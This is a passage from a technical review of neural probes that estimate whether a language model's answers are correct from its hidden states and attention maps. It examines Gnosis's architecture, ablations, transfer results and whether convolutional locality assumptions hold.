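With d = 1 this is an ordinary convolution. With d = 4 it spans nine positions with the same three weights, and in a 12,000-token text it combines passages about 250 tokens apart. Gnosis uses several dilations, and each of the 192 features has its own window. The convolutions therefore rely on neighbouring tokens being related, but not on any relation between neighbouring hidden coordinates. A gating step then averages each feature over the whole text and uses the averages to strengthen some features and weaken others.

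Three layers of self-attention follow, and attention pooling with several learned queries then reduces the 192 positions to a few summary vectors. The pooling comes from an architecture designed for unordered sets, and Ghasemabadi and Niu describe no position codes in this branch. If there are none, information about which positions are adjacent comes only from the convolutions and any trace of position in the hidden states.

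### The attention-map branch

Each layer of the base model runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. For a text of S tokens, each head produces an S-by-S attention map. Row i holds token i's attention weights for itself and earlier tokens, which add up to one. For a 12,000-token text, each map has 144 million entries. Gnosis uses the maps from one layer in five and shrinks each to 256 by 256 cells, so each cell covers about 47 by 47 entries in this example.

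It then summarises each map with a small CNN, which treats the map as an image, and with fixed formulas for statistics such as entropy, which measures how widely the attention is spread. Suppose that in a three-token text, one head makes every token attend only to itself, and another makes every token attend only to the first. Every row of both maps has zero entropy, because each token attends to only one token. The share of attention on the diagonal distinguishes the maps, since it is 1 for the first head and 1/3 for the second. Other statistics describe where attention is centred and how patchy the map is.

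Convolution assumes that nearby inputs are related, which is easier to justify for attention maps than for the coordinates of a hidden state. Adjacent cells in an attention map correspond to the same or neighbouring tokens. A head that always attends a fixed number of tokens back produces a diagonal stripe, which one small convolutional filter can detect anywhere along its length.

Gnosis puts the summaries into a second grid, with layers as rows and heads as columns, along with learned codes for each layer and head. Axial convolutions mix this grid along its rows and columns, and attention pooling reduces it to one vector. The convolution along the head axis treats head 3 as closer to head 4 than to head 12, although the order of heads is probably arbitrary. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) found no single informative head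 common to three model families. Gnosis then joins the vectors from its two branches, and a small gated perceptron turns them into a confidence estimate.

### Training and main results

Ghasemabadi and Niu trained a separate Gnosis for each of five base models. They used two answers to each of about 14,000 competition-style mathematics problems and one answer to each of 40,000 TriviaQA questions. This gave them up to 68,000 labelled answers, over eight times as many as ACT-ViT had for one pair of base model and dataset. For the largest base model, generating the answers and training the probe took about 12 hours on two graphics cards and cost around $25.

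The tests used recent mathematics competitions, 18,000 other TriviaQA questions, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that was not in the training data. These are the AUROCs:

| Base model | Mathematics | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
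| gpt-oss-20B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

On Qwen3 1.7B, a perceptron that reads only the final answer token's hidden state had AUROCs of 0.86, 0.71 and 0.69 on the three tests, and its ECE was about twice that of Gnosis on each. Ghasemabadi and Niu conclude that correctness is a property of the whole answer and can't be read from the last token alone.

The gap is large, but the perceptron is a weak baseline. On MMLU-Pro, it did worse than an untrained score based on the entropy of the base model's token probabilities, which had an AUROC of 0.73. *ActMap* also provides contrary evidence, at least for trivia, where a summary of the end of the answer that covered every layer was nearly as good as a summary of the whole answer.

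Gnosis also did well against much larger models that judge the written answer. Ghasemabadi and Niu compared it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on twelve combinations of base model and test, and Gemini ranked answers better in only three. But unlike Gnosis, none of these judges had trained on the labelled answers. A text classifier trained on the same answers would have been a harder comparison.

That omission matters because, as Subhnil and colleagues point out, the length of the reasoning, the form of the answer and the difficulty of the problem all predict whether Qwen3's mathematical solutions are correct. Gnosis could easily detect length, since stretching a short text to 192 positions makes it unusually smooth. It is unknown how much of its 0.95 would remain after controlling for these factors.

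### What the attention maps add

Ghasemabadi and Niu trained each branch separately on Qwen3 1.7B.

| Input | Mathematics | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both branches | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Hidden states only | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Attention maps only | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Adding the attention maps to the hidden states raised AUROC by 3 points on mathematics, by 2 on MMLU-Pro and not at all on TriviaQA. The researchers explain this difference by saying that attention patterns reveal more about long reasoning than about short factual answers. Part of the gain on mathematics could come from the larger network, although enlarging the hidden-state branch from 2.6 to 3.5 million parameters raised its AUROC only to 0.93.

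In an independent study, *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) also found that hidden states contain most of the signal about whether answers to factual questions are correct. Using 30,000 questions that require combining several facts, they trained CNNs over tokens on every combination of four kinds of input from Qwen3.5-9B: hidden states from one layer, token probabilities, the sizes and effects of each layer's updates, and attention statistics.

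When the model answered from memory, the best combination had an AUROC of 0.839 on questions similar to the training questions, compared with 0.834 for hidden states alone. On three datasets of simpler questions outside the training data, the combination was ahead by 0.7 to 1.9 points. These gains come from all the extra inputs together, so the part due to attention is probably smaller. The study didn't include long mathematical solutions, so it doesn't test the larger gain that Gnosis got on such solutions.

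### Removing parts of the hidden-state branch

The more detailed ablations give one AUROC per design and no error bars. They seem to use the mathematics test on Qwen3 1.7B, because each complete branch scores 0.92, as it did on that test. The competitions in the test contain fewer than 200 problems in total. The reported shares of right, wrong and missing answers match 621, 661 and 102 out of 1,384, which would be eight answers to each of 173 problems.

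With that many answers, an AUROC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.01 if all the answers are independent, and a larger one if groups of eight belong to the same problem. Comparing two probes on the same answers cancels some of this error, but training the same design twice gives slightly different results. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 is therefore little evidence that one design is better. Ghasemabadi and Niu also appear to have chosen the final design using these same scores, which would slightly favour it.

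| Hidden-state branch | Parameters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2.6 million | 0.92 |
| No gating | 2.6 million | 0.91 |
| Convolutions without dilation | 2.4 million | 0.90 |
| No convolutions or gating | 2.4 million | 0.89 |
| Mean pooling instead of attention pooling | 2.1 million | 0.89 |
| No self-attention between positions | 1.3 million | 0.85 |
| Perceptron on pooled states | 0.7 million | 0.82 |

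(For the version without convolutions, the paper's text gives a drop of 0.04, while its table gives 0.03.)

The perceptron scores 0.82. A network with convolutions but no self-attention scores 0.03 higher, and one with self-attention but no convolutions scores 0.07 higher. The complete branch, which has both, scores 0.10 higher, the sum of the two separate gains. Convolution and self-attention therefore seem to contribute different things, since if they did the same job, their combined gain would be smaller than that sum. This evidence is only suggestive, because the perceptron also lacks attention pooling, which the other three networks have.

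Some of the removals also made the network much smaller. Taking out self-attention halved the number of parameters, so the drop to 0.85 might partly reflect size. But when Ghasemabadi and Niu kept every part and cut the number of features from 192 to 96, the branch still reached 0.88 with only 0.8 million parameters. It beat the larger network without self-attention by 3 points and the pooled perceptron, which is almost the same size, by 6. Size therefore can't explain most of the difference between designs.

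Adding self-attention layers raised AUROC with diminishing returns, from 0.89 with one layer to 0.92 with three and 0.93 with five. Doubling the number of positions didn't raise AUROC, and neither did doubling the number of features to 384, which more than tripled the number of parameters.

Why the convolutions help is less clear. Ghasemabadi and Niu describe them as a denoising stage that captures local patterns at several scales. But if the branch has no position codes, removing the convolutions also removes nearly all information about the order of the text. The 3-point gain might then come from information about which parts of the answer came early or late, rather than from local patterns. Replacing the convolutions with position codes would test whether order information alone is enough to produce the gain.

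Comparing the complete branch with the pooled perceptron also overstates the branch's gain. The pooled perceptron scores 0.82, lower than the 0.86 of the perceptron on the final token, apparently on the same questions. Averaging thousands of final-layer states evidently hides some of the signal. The complete branch gains 10 points over the pooled perceptron but 6 over the perceptron on the final token.

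### Removing parts of the attention-map branch

| Attention-map branch | Parameters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.4 million | 0.92 |
| Global Transformer instead of grid convolutions | 4.5 million | 0.92 |
| No codes for layer and head | 1.4 million | 0.90 |
| Mean pooling instead of attention pooling | 0.9 million | 0.85 |
| No grid convolutions | 1.1 million | 0.84 |

Removing the convolutions across layers and heads lowers AUROC by 8 points, far more than removing the convolutions in the other branch. A drop that large is hard to explain by chance or by the loss of 0.3 million parameters. Ghasemabadi and Niu infer that heads are not independent predictors and that the probe has to combine them.

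The Transformer lets every head interact directly with every other, wherever they are in the grid, and gets the same result as the convolutions. The benefit evidently comes from mixing information between heads. The convolutions do this with a third of the parameters, which is enough to make them a sensible choice. If neighbouring heads were specially related, we might expect the convolutions to do better, though the Transformer could also have learned such a relation from the codes for layer and head.

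Inside each map, the CNN is less important than one might expect. With the attention-map branch alone, the AUROCs were:

| Summary of each map | Mathematics | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and statistics | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| CNN only | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Statistics only | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The learned convolutions beat the fixed statistics by 3 or 4 points on trivia and MMLU-Pro. They had no advantage on mathematics, where adding attention maps to the hidden states helped most. Some of the fixed statistics also capture locality, since they measure how much attention stays near the diagonal.

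Two other results are oddly low, well below the 0.79 AUROC of the untrained entropy score. Shrinking each map from 256 by 256 cells to 64 by 64 lowered AUROC from 0.92 to 0.68, and using only the first and last layers gave 0.64. Enlarging the maps to 512 by 512 made no difference. Perhaps the useful patterns disappear when a cell covers 190 tokens a side instead of 47. But a CNN designed for the larger maps may also have trained badly on the smaller ones, and one run of each setup isn't enough to tell.

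*Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) treats each attention map as a graph in which attention links the tokens, rather than as an image. The probe's inputs are the largest eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix, which is a diagonal matrix of each token's total attention minus the map itself. Since tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, the Laplacian is triangular and its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. Renumbering the tokens would not change these eigenvalues, so they don't depend on which tokens are neighbours.

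Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, keep the attention graph and run a neural network on it. The network updates each token's vector with information from the tokens linked to it by attention, even if they are thousands of words away. It treats tokens as close if the base model's attention links them, rather than if they are near each other in the text. This seems a more natural assumption for attention maps. Both papers report better results than earlier attention-based methods, but Ghasemabadi and Niu include neither in their comparison.

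### A benchmark where the architectures hardly differ

The gains from convolution and attention in Gnosis may not carry over to other tasks. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compared more than ten kinds of probe on six reasoning models. The probes were trained on 10,000 questions and tested on about 52,000 from other datasets in medicine, finance, law, mathematics and general reasoning. Each probe had at most 3.2 million parameters and up to 100 rounds of tuning, which makes the comparison unusually fair.

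The probes read one hidden state for each "chunk" of the reasoning, a passage that ends where the model changes direction or checks itself. A one-dimensional convolution over the chunks had an average AUROC of 0.653, and a Transformer on a graph linking each chunk to later ones had 0.656. The convolution had slightly lower ECE (0.165 against 0.175). A small language model that read only the text of the reasoning had the highest AUROC, 0.672.

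These differences are all within the variation between base models. Khanmohammadi and colleagues suspect that the limit is what the chunk states contain, and the architecture may matter little once most of the detail is gone. Gnosis starts from a finer summary and also uses attention maps. Two of its three tests also resembled its training questions, which gave it an advantage.

### Scoring unfinished answers

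Gnosis pools every text to the same size, so the same model can also score unfinished answers. Ghasemabadi and Niu trained it only on complete answers, but with just the first 40% of a mathematical solution, it did as well as the final-token perceptron and an 8-billion-parameter reward model (a model trained to score answers) did with the whole solution. The researchers suggest that an operator could use early scores to stop a failing attempt or pass the question to a stronger model.

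However, an operator cannot know when a solution is 40% complete, because its final length is unknown until it ends. An early score may also mostly reflect how hard the problem is, which would make it closer to P(IK) than to confidence in this attempt. It would then still be useful for passing hard questions on, but less useful for deciding whether to try again. Ghasemabadi and Niu had eight answers to each problem, so they could have tested this by calculating AUROC within problems, but they report only pooled figures.

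Results from Subhnil and colleagues suggest that detecting when a solution goes wrong is much harder than predicting whether its final answer will be right. They took wrong solutions by Qwen3 models, restarted the model from many points in each one, and counted how often it still reached the right answer. In some solutions, the model could recover until a particular step but almost never did after it. On the 8B model, their Transformer probe gave 81% of these wrong solutions a final confidence of at least 0.5. No single probe they tested located the step where recovery became rare more accurately than a rule based only on the solution's length. Their probes did not read attention maps, so Gnosis might do better.

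Speed is one of Gnosis's main attractions. It takes about 25 milliseconds per answer, whether answers run up to 12,000 tokens or up to 24,000, while the reward model takes 930 milliseconds at the shorter limit and 2,465 at the longer one. But doubling an answer's length quadruples the number of entries in every attention map, so the 25 milliseconds probably don't include extracting and shrinking the maps. Fast attention software avoids storing full maps, so an operator might have to give up some of the software's speed to obtain them.

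### Judging larger models of the same family

Ghasemabadi and Niu also used the Gnosis trained on Qwen3 1.7B to judge answers from two larger Qwen3 models, with no further training.

| Test | 4B Thinking, own probe | 4B Thinking, 1.7B's probe | 8B, own probe | 8B, 1.7B's probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| TriviaQA | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

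The borrowed probe ranked answers almost as well as the larger models' own probes, but its calibration was worse on two of the three tests. On the 4B model, ECE rose from 0.05 to 0.18 on mathematics and to 0.16 on MMLU-Pro, though it stayed low on trivia.

They take this as a sign that errors leave the same internal structure in models of different sizes. That conclusion is doubtful, because the hidden states of the three models have 2,048, 2,560 and 4,096 numbers, and a probe built for the first can't take the other two as input. Most likely the 1.7B model processed the larger model's answer, and the probe used the 1.7B model's states. The experiment would then show that a small model's internal states reveal errors in text from a larger related model, which is useful but isn't evidence about the larger model's states. This would also explain why *ActMap*, which did apply a classifier to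 another model's states, found almost no transfer from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B. An operator would also have to run the small model over each answer, which adds to the 25 milliseconds.

Ghasemabadi and Niu say that Gnosis can't assess models with unrelated architectures, and that even within a family it works best when the model it was trained on and the model it assesses write in a similar style. It transfers better between two models that reason at length than from one of them to a model that answers directly.

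## Do hidden states have local structure that a convolution can use?

Beigi and colleagues credited their CNN's results to local structure in the internal states. That could be true along the layer axis of their image, because neighbouring layers are related. It is very unlikely to be true along the longer axis, which contains the hidden coordinates, because their order is arbitrary.

A convolution assumes that nearby inputs are related (locality) and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, so the same filter, or set of weights, can be used at every position (weight sharing). It also assumes that small patterns build larger ones, as edges in a photograph form eyes and eyes form part of a face. One assumption can hold without the others. In a table of monthly toy sales, neighbouring months are related, but weight sharing is a poor fit because a sharp rise means something different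 in December than in March.

The evidence on each axis comes to roughly this:

| Axis | Neighbours related? | Same pattern, same meaning? | Small patterns build larger ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden coordinates | No | No | No |
| Layers | Yes | Partly | Unknown |
| Tokens | Yes | Mostly | Plausible in long answers |
| Attention heads in a layer | Hardly | No | No |

### The order of the hidden coordinates is arbitrary

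Suppose someone reorders the 4,096 hidden coordinates of LLaMA-2-7B. A layer reads a hidden state h only through weighted sums such as

Σⱼ W(i, j) h(j).

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so it stays the same if the weights move along with the coordinates. Before forming these sums, the layer rescales h with an operation called RMSNorm, which turns coordinate j into

g(j) h(j) / √((1/d) Σₖ h(k)²).

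Here d is the number of coordinates and g(j) is a learned number called a gain. The square root doesn't depend on the order of the coordinates, so only the gains need reordering. The layer then adds its output to the hidden state, and reordering the rows of its output weights puts each number in its new position. If we also apply the same reordering to the token vectors at the start and the scoring step at the end, the model behaves exactly as before. *GradMetaNet* (2025) explains that the residual connections force every layer to use the same reordering.

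Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves this and checks it on seven models, including Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Random reorderings changed the models' output scores by at most 0.000128, which is rounding error. As a control, an invalid transformation of GPT-2 changed its scores by 105.8.

The proof alone doesn't rule out that training happens to put related coordinates side by side. But designers normally draw the initial weights at random, in the same way for every coordinate, and the usual training rules treat all coordinates alike, so training is as likely to end in one order as in any other. A hidden state with 4,096 coordinates has more than 10^13,000 possible orders.

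Reordering the coordinates of a hidden state can change the features a CNN computes, even if the base model's weights are reordered to match, so that it behaves identically. Take the hidden state (1, 0, 3, 0) and a convolutional filter that adds each number to its right-hand neighbour. The sums are 1, 3 and 3, so the maximum is 3. Swapping the second and third coordinates gives (1, 3, 0, 0), with sums of 4, 3 and 0 and a maximum of 4. A linear probe can give both states the same score if its weights are swapped too. With weights (2, 5, 1, 7), the first state scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, and with weights (2, 1, 5, 7), the second state also scores 5.

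Sweeney shows that in models with RMSNorm, the sign of each coordinate is also arbitrary. The sign affects ACT-ViT's output, although the order of the coordinates doesn't, because ACT-ViT treats them as channels. Its max-pooling reduces the values 0.3, −1.2, 0.8 and 0.5 of a single coordinate to 0.8, but in an equivalent model with that coordinate's sign flipped, the result would be 1.2. The part of the signal that ACT-ViT discards therefore depends on an arbitrary result of training, which it could avoid by keeping the lowest value as well. Bar-Shalom and colleagues suggest that a future design could replace the separate adapter for each base model with a shared module that exploits the freedom to reorder coordinates.

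### Why a CNN can still learn from one model

The order of the coordinates is arbitrary but fixed within any one trained model. A filter placed over coordinates 1,700 to 1,706 therefore reads the same seven coordinates for every answer, and it may learn a useful combination of them. The order is also fairly stable under further training. Sweeney found that fine-tuned models in the Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families kept between 96.2% and 100% of coordinates in their original places. Between separately trained generations, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, only a small share of coordinates had stable counterparts.

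The CNN loses efficiency. Two particular coordinates that are useful together fit in the same window of seven in only about 0.3% of possible orders. Even the last stage of ResNet-18, which covers up to 435 adjacent coordinates, could include both in at most about 20% of orders. The filter also applies the same weights to unrelated coordinates at every other position, and the final averaging mixes all the results together.

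However, InternalInspector's filters span layers as well as coordinates. Comparing one coordinate across several layers makes sense whatever order the coordinates are in. So if local structure helped that CNN, it was probably structure across layers.

### Neighbouring layers are similar

Each layer adds an update to the hidden state from the layer before, which tends to make the two states similar. Researchers usually measure this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. If the update is at right angles to the previous state and r times as long, the similarity between the old state and the new one is

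1 / √(1 + r²).

If a layer's update is at right angles to the existing hidden state, the cosine similarity between the states before and after the update is 0.995 when the update is a tenth as long as the existing state, and 0.95 when it is a third as long. *Deja Vu* (2023) reports that in the OPT family of models, after the first layer, the existing state was much longer than the update and nearly at right angles to it.

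Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, measured the similarity between neighbouring layers in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on logic and mathematics problems. It exceeded 0.95 in the later middle layers, for example layers 23 to 28, and was lower in the earlier ones. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024) found that a linear map could reproduce the change from one layer to the next almost perfectly in all the models tested.

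How quickly similarity falls with distance depends on the base model. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, compared every pair of layers in five models on ordinary web text. Their scores correspond to these averages:

| Base model | Average similarity over all pairs of layers |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.52 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.53 |
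| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.64 |

In Llama, OLMo and Mistral, similarity is concentrated among nearby layers, while in the Qwen models even distant layers are fairly similar. A convolution over layers would therefore have more local structure to use in Llama than in Qwen.

Cosine similarity can mislead, though, because a few very large coordinates can dominate it. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu, 2026) studied LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Its early layers looked almost identical, even 15 or more layers apart, but much of that similarity came from a single coordinate. In Llama-3.1-8B, the early layers were distinct and the later ones more alike, and removing the largest coordinate barely changed the similarities.

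Similarity between layers does not show that they are useful for estimating confidence. Reading two identical layers would add nothing over reading one, and the evidence about correctness may lie in the small part that differs between similar layers. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that similarity is a poor guide to which layers the base model needs. Removing layers chosen by their measured effect on accuracy harmed the model less than removing layers chosen by similarity.

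Weight sharing is harder to justify than locality along the layer axis. Shao and colleagues propose that the first layers turn language into abstract concepts, the middle ones reason and the last ones turn the result back into language. They base this on comparing the hidden states for the same question in two languages, which grew more alike towards the middle layers and diverged again near the end. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) found a related difference by shuffling the order of the base model's layers. Shuffling did serious damage among the early layers and the last two, but order mattered much less for the layers in between. A filter that works at layer 15 may therefore work at layer 16 but not at layer 2 or 31. Adding position codes or using separate weights for each layer would allow for that.

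### Probes that read the updates between layers

The simplest way to use the similarity between layers is to subtract each layer's hidden state from the next, which leaves only the update. A convolutional filter with weights −1 and 1 over two neighbouring layers does this. *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and reduces each update to a single number.

For a given token and layer, they measure how far the update points towards the hidden state of each token in the context, and turn the results into weights with softmax. They then use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare these weights with the base model's attention scores, averaged over heads, for the tokens that receive the most attention. The divergence is 0 for identical sets of weights and 1 for sets that don't overlap. For example, if the attention weights on three tokens are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the divergence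 is 0 when the update's weights are the same and 0.37 when they are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7.

Zhang and colleagues take a low score to mean that attention drove the update, and a high score to mean that the feed-forward part did. That interpretation is doubtful because attention transforms each token's hidden state before adding it in, so an update that comes entirely from attention doesn't have to point towards the hidden states of the tokens it draws on. The score could still be a useful feature.

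Averaging over tokens leaves one number per layer, and a perceptron with fewer than 16,000 weights turns these numbers into a confidence score. Across three base models and four datasets, the perceptron had a higher AUROC than SAPLMA in 10 of 12 cases, and averaged 0.788 to SAPLMA's 0.763. In the other two cases, both on TriviaQA, it was 5.4 points lower with Qwen2.5-7B and 3.3 points lower with Llama-3-8B.

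On Gemma-2, which has 42 layers, removing the middle third of the scores lowered the average AUROC by 7.5 points. Removing the deep third lowered it by 5.5 points, and removing the early third lowered it by 2.7. The probe therefore benefits from using scores from all three parts of the model. But the perceptron gives each layer its own weights, so it doesn't rely on locality and would train just as well with the layers in a different order.

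The scores also show a problem with weight sharing. In Qwen2.5-7B, they are low in layers 0 to 3, highest around layers 10 to 15 and lower again after layer 21. This pattern is nearly the same on all four datasets. A score that is normal at layer 12 would be very unusual at layer 2, but a filter without information about depth would treat it the same way at both layers.

### Neighbouring tokens form phrases and steps

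All three assumptions are most plausible along the token axis. Neighbouring words form phrases, phrases form sentences, and sentences form the steps of an argument. The base model also applies the same weights at every token, so a hidden coordinate should mean roughly the same thing early and late in an answer. There are exceptions, though. Conzelmann and colleagues note that ordinary language models produce extreme values at particular tokens or positions.

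One of Zhang and colleagues' examples shows both the appeal of locality and its limits. They applied their probe to individual tokens in the wrong answer "The Vietnam War draft." It gave the three content words low confidences of 0.19, 0.28 and 0.17, but gave "The" 0.98 and the full stop 0.99. In another wrong answer, 18.5 hectares, the digits 1, 8 and 5 received 0.34, 0.99 and 0.27. The first answer looks like a run of related tokens and the second does not. (The probe had trained on averages over whole answers, so its judgments of single tokens are rough.)

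The best direct test of token order comes from a related task, which is to mark the individual tokens in an answer that contain invented content. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares four detectors, each trained ten times:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on each token | 0.730 |
| Perceptron on each token | 0.765 |
| Two-way recurrent network, tokens shuffled | 0.791 |
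| Two-way recurrent network, tokens in order | 0.840 |

The two recurrent networks have the same design and receive the same tokens, so the 4.9-point difference between them is due to token order. Networks that read in only one direction also beat the one given shuffled tokens, with AUROCs of 0.802 forwards and 0.817 backwards.

This doesn't show that confidence probes would gain as much. Invented content often runs over several adjacent tokens, so a token's neighbours are especially informative when each token is labelled separately. A confidence probe produces only one number for the whole answer, and Sharma and colleagues gained very little from token order on short factual answers. A recurrent network can also use order over long distances, so part of the 4.9 points may come from that rather than from local structure.

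There is good evidence that consecutive sentences in longer texts have related hidden states. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) models the states as a sequence that switches between a few regimes, each with its own rule for how the state changes from one sentence to the next. This model predicted the states better than a single linear rule did, and shuffling the sentences made its predictions worse in every setting tested. The experiment did not test whether such patterns can be used to detect wrong answers.

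### Measuring how smoothly the states change

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in One Round*, tried to predict correctness from the shape of the path that hidden states trace from token to token. They hypothesize that the path is smooth when a model is confident and jagged when it is uncertain. Their method, Structural Confidence, describes each path with 70 numbers.

Of the 70 numbers, 48 are spectral. A Fourier transform along the token axis splits the path into slow and fast waves, and the probe keeps the average and maximum strength of each of the 16 slowest. It also builds a graph that links similar tokens and takes 16 eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix. Six numbers describe local variation, such as the average distance between one token's state and the next. The last 16 are a histogram of the distances between all pairs of tokens. A set of decision trees turns all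 70 into a confidence estimate. None of the 70 numbers depends on the order of the hidden coordinates.

The answers came from GPT-4o, whose hidden states are not public, so Yang and colleagues ran the question and answer through BERT, a much smaller and older model, and used BERT's final-layer states. The method therefore measures how BERT processes GPT-4o's text, which can't directly reveal whether GPT-4o was uncertain. These are the AUROCs on general claims (FEVER), scientific claims (SciFact) and biographies (WikiBio):

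| Features | FEVER | SciFact | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | 0.555 | 0.475 | 0.504 |
| Local variation | 0.534 | 0.515 | 0.565 |
| Distances between all pairs | 0.552 | 0.522 | 0.540 |
| All 70 numbers | 0.573 | 0.460 | 0.543 |
| Embedding of the text | 0.682 | 0.255 | 0.683 |
| All 70 numbers and the embedding | 0.683 | 0.335 | 0.686 |

The structural features performed close to chance. Adding them to an embedding (a vector that summarises the text's meaning) raised AUROC by 0.001 on FEVER and 0.003 on WikiBio. The gain on SciFact was larger, but AUROC was still far below 0.5, which suggests that the training and test answers differed in some important way.

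The table also allows a rough check on locality, because shuffling the tokens would change most of the local-variation features but not the histogram. Local variation did better on WikiBio and the histogram did better on the other two datasets, so there is no sign that neighbouring tokens were especially informative. The numbers are too noisy to show more than that. The embedding alone scores 0.255 on SciFact in this table but 0.350 in the paper's ablation table.

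### Attention heads and attention links

The order of the attention heads within a layer is arbitrary for much the same reason as the order of the coordinates. A layer adds up its heads' contributions, and the sum doesn't depend on their order. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) includes reordering heads among the changes that leave a Transformer's behaviour the same. However, in many recent models, small groups of adjacent heads share their keys and values, so head 3 may have more in common with head 4 than with head 12.

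Unlike the hidden coordinates, heads can have a different order in every layer, because no running sum connects head 3 of one layer with head 3 of the next. So the heads have no natural order along either the rows or the columns of Gnosis's grid of layers and heads. The learned codes for layer and head at least let the network distinguish the heads.

Attention links can also define which tokens count as neighbours, as they do in CHARM, the graph network that Frasca and colleagues built. It connects two tokens if any head in any layer gives the link a weight above 0.05, which in one test left out about 91% of the possible links. Each link carries the attention weights from all heads. Each token starts with the attention it pays to itself and, optionally, its hidden state from one layer. The network then updates every token's vector v(i) by

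v(i) ← U(v(i), Σⱼ M(v(i), v(j), e(i, j))),

where e(i, j) holds the attention weights on the link, U and M are small perceptrons, and the sum runs over the tokens linked to i. CHARM uses the same M for every link and widens its view by repeating the update, so it keeps weight sharing and stacking. It changes only what counts as a neighbour.

Frasca and colleagues tested it on answers from Mistral-7B about film roles, the meaning of pronouns, and arithmetic. The table includes the Laplacian method of Binkowski and colleagues.

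| Probe | Film roles | Pronouns | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear probe of three layers | 0.770 | 0.766 | 0.781 |
| Laplacian eigenvalues | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.736 |
| CHARM, attention only | 0.803 | 0.704 | 0.765 |
| CHARM, attention and layer 24 | 0.797 | 0.778 | 0.808 |

With hidden states included, CHARM beat the best linear probe by 1.2 to 2.7 points. To measure what the graph contributed, Frasca and colleagues removed all links and tuned the remaining network separately. AUROC fell from 0.817 (with layer 32 instead of 24) to 0.806 on arithmetic, and from 0.754 to 0.708 on finding unsupported words in news summaries. The graph seems to matter much more for locating errors in summaries than for judging whole answers to arithmetic questions.

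Removing the links also removed the attention weights between different tokens, so the network lost information as well as structure. Randomly rewiring the links while keeping their weights would show whether it matters which tokens are neighbours.

### How to test whether locality helps

The most direct test is to shuffle either the hidden coordinates or the layers in the same way for every answer, train the same convolutional network from scratch and see whether it does worse. A perceptron on the flattened array should do equally well with or without the shuffle, so it serves as a check on the procedure. The test needs several random orders, since a single one may do well by chance.

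Shuffling the hidden coordinates should make no difference on average, even to a CNN, because their original order was arbitrary. If InternalInspector's CNN did clearly worse after this shuffle, the reordering argument would be incomplete. Shuffling the layers, however, might well make the CNN perform worse.

Shuffling tokens requires more care, because a complete shuffle also destroys the information about what came early and what came late. Shuffling only within short blocks of, say, eight tokens would keep that information and remove most of the fine local structure. Shuffling the blocks while keeping the order inside each one would do the reverse. Any padding should stay at the end, so that the shuffle doesn't change how the input represents the answer's length.

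Another test is to compare filters of width three with filters of width one, which process each position separately. A convolutional layer with 64 channels and filters of width three has 3 × 64 × 64 = 12,288 weights, and one with 111 channels and filters of width one has almost the same number, 12,321. But the wider filters might do better because they combine positions, whether or not those positions are adjacent. A fairer comparison is with a filter that reads three positions chosen at random and then fixed, since it also combines positions and has the same number of weights as a filter of width three.

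No published study of confidence probes appears to have shuffled hidden coordinates or layers in this way, or to have compared convolutions with filters of width one at equal size. The closest test is the token shuffle in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion*, which used a recurrent network on a different task. These tests would take little compute, because a researcher could run them on stored hidden states without running the base model again.

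## How can probe architectures be compared fairly?

Comparisons between probe architectures usually change several things at once, unlike shuffling a probe's inputs, which changes only one. For example, Bar-Shalom and colleagues' perceptron had far more weights than ACT-ViT, and Beigi and colleagues' CNN used every layer while SAPLMA used only the last. Any of these differences can change AUROC by a few points, and changing the loss can matter more than changing the encoder, as it did for InternalInspector.

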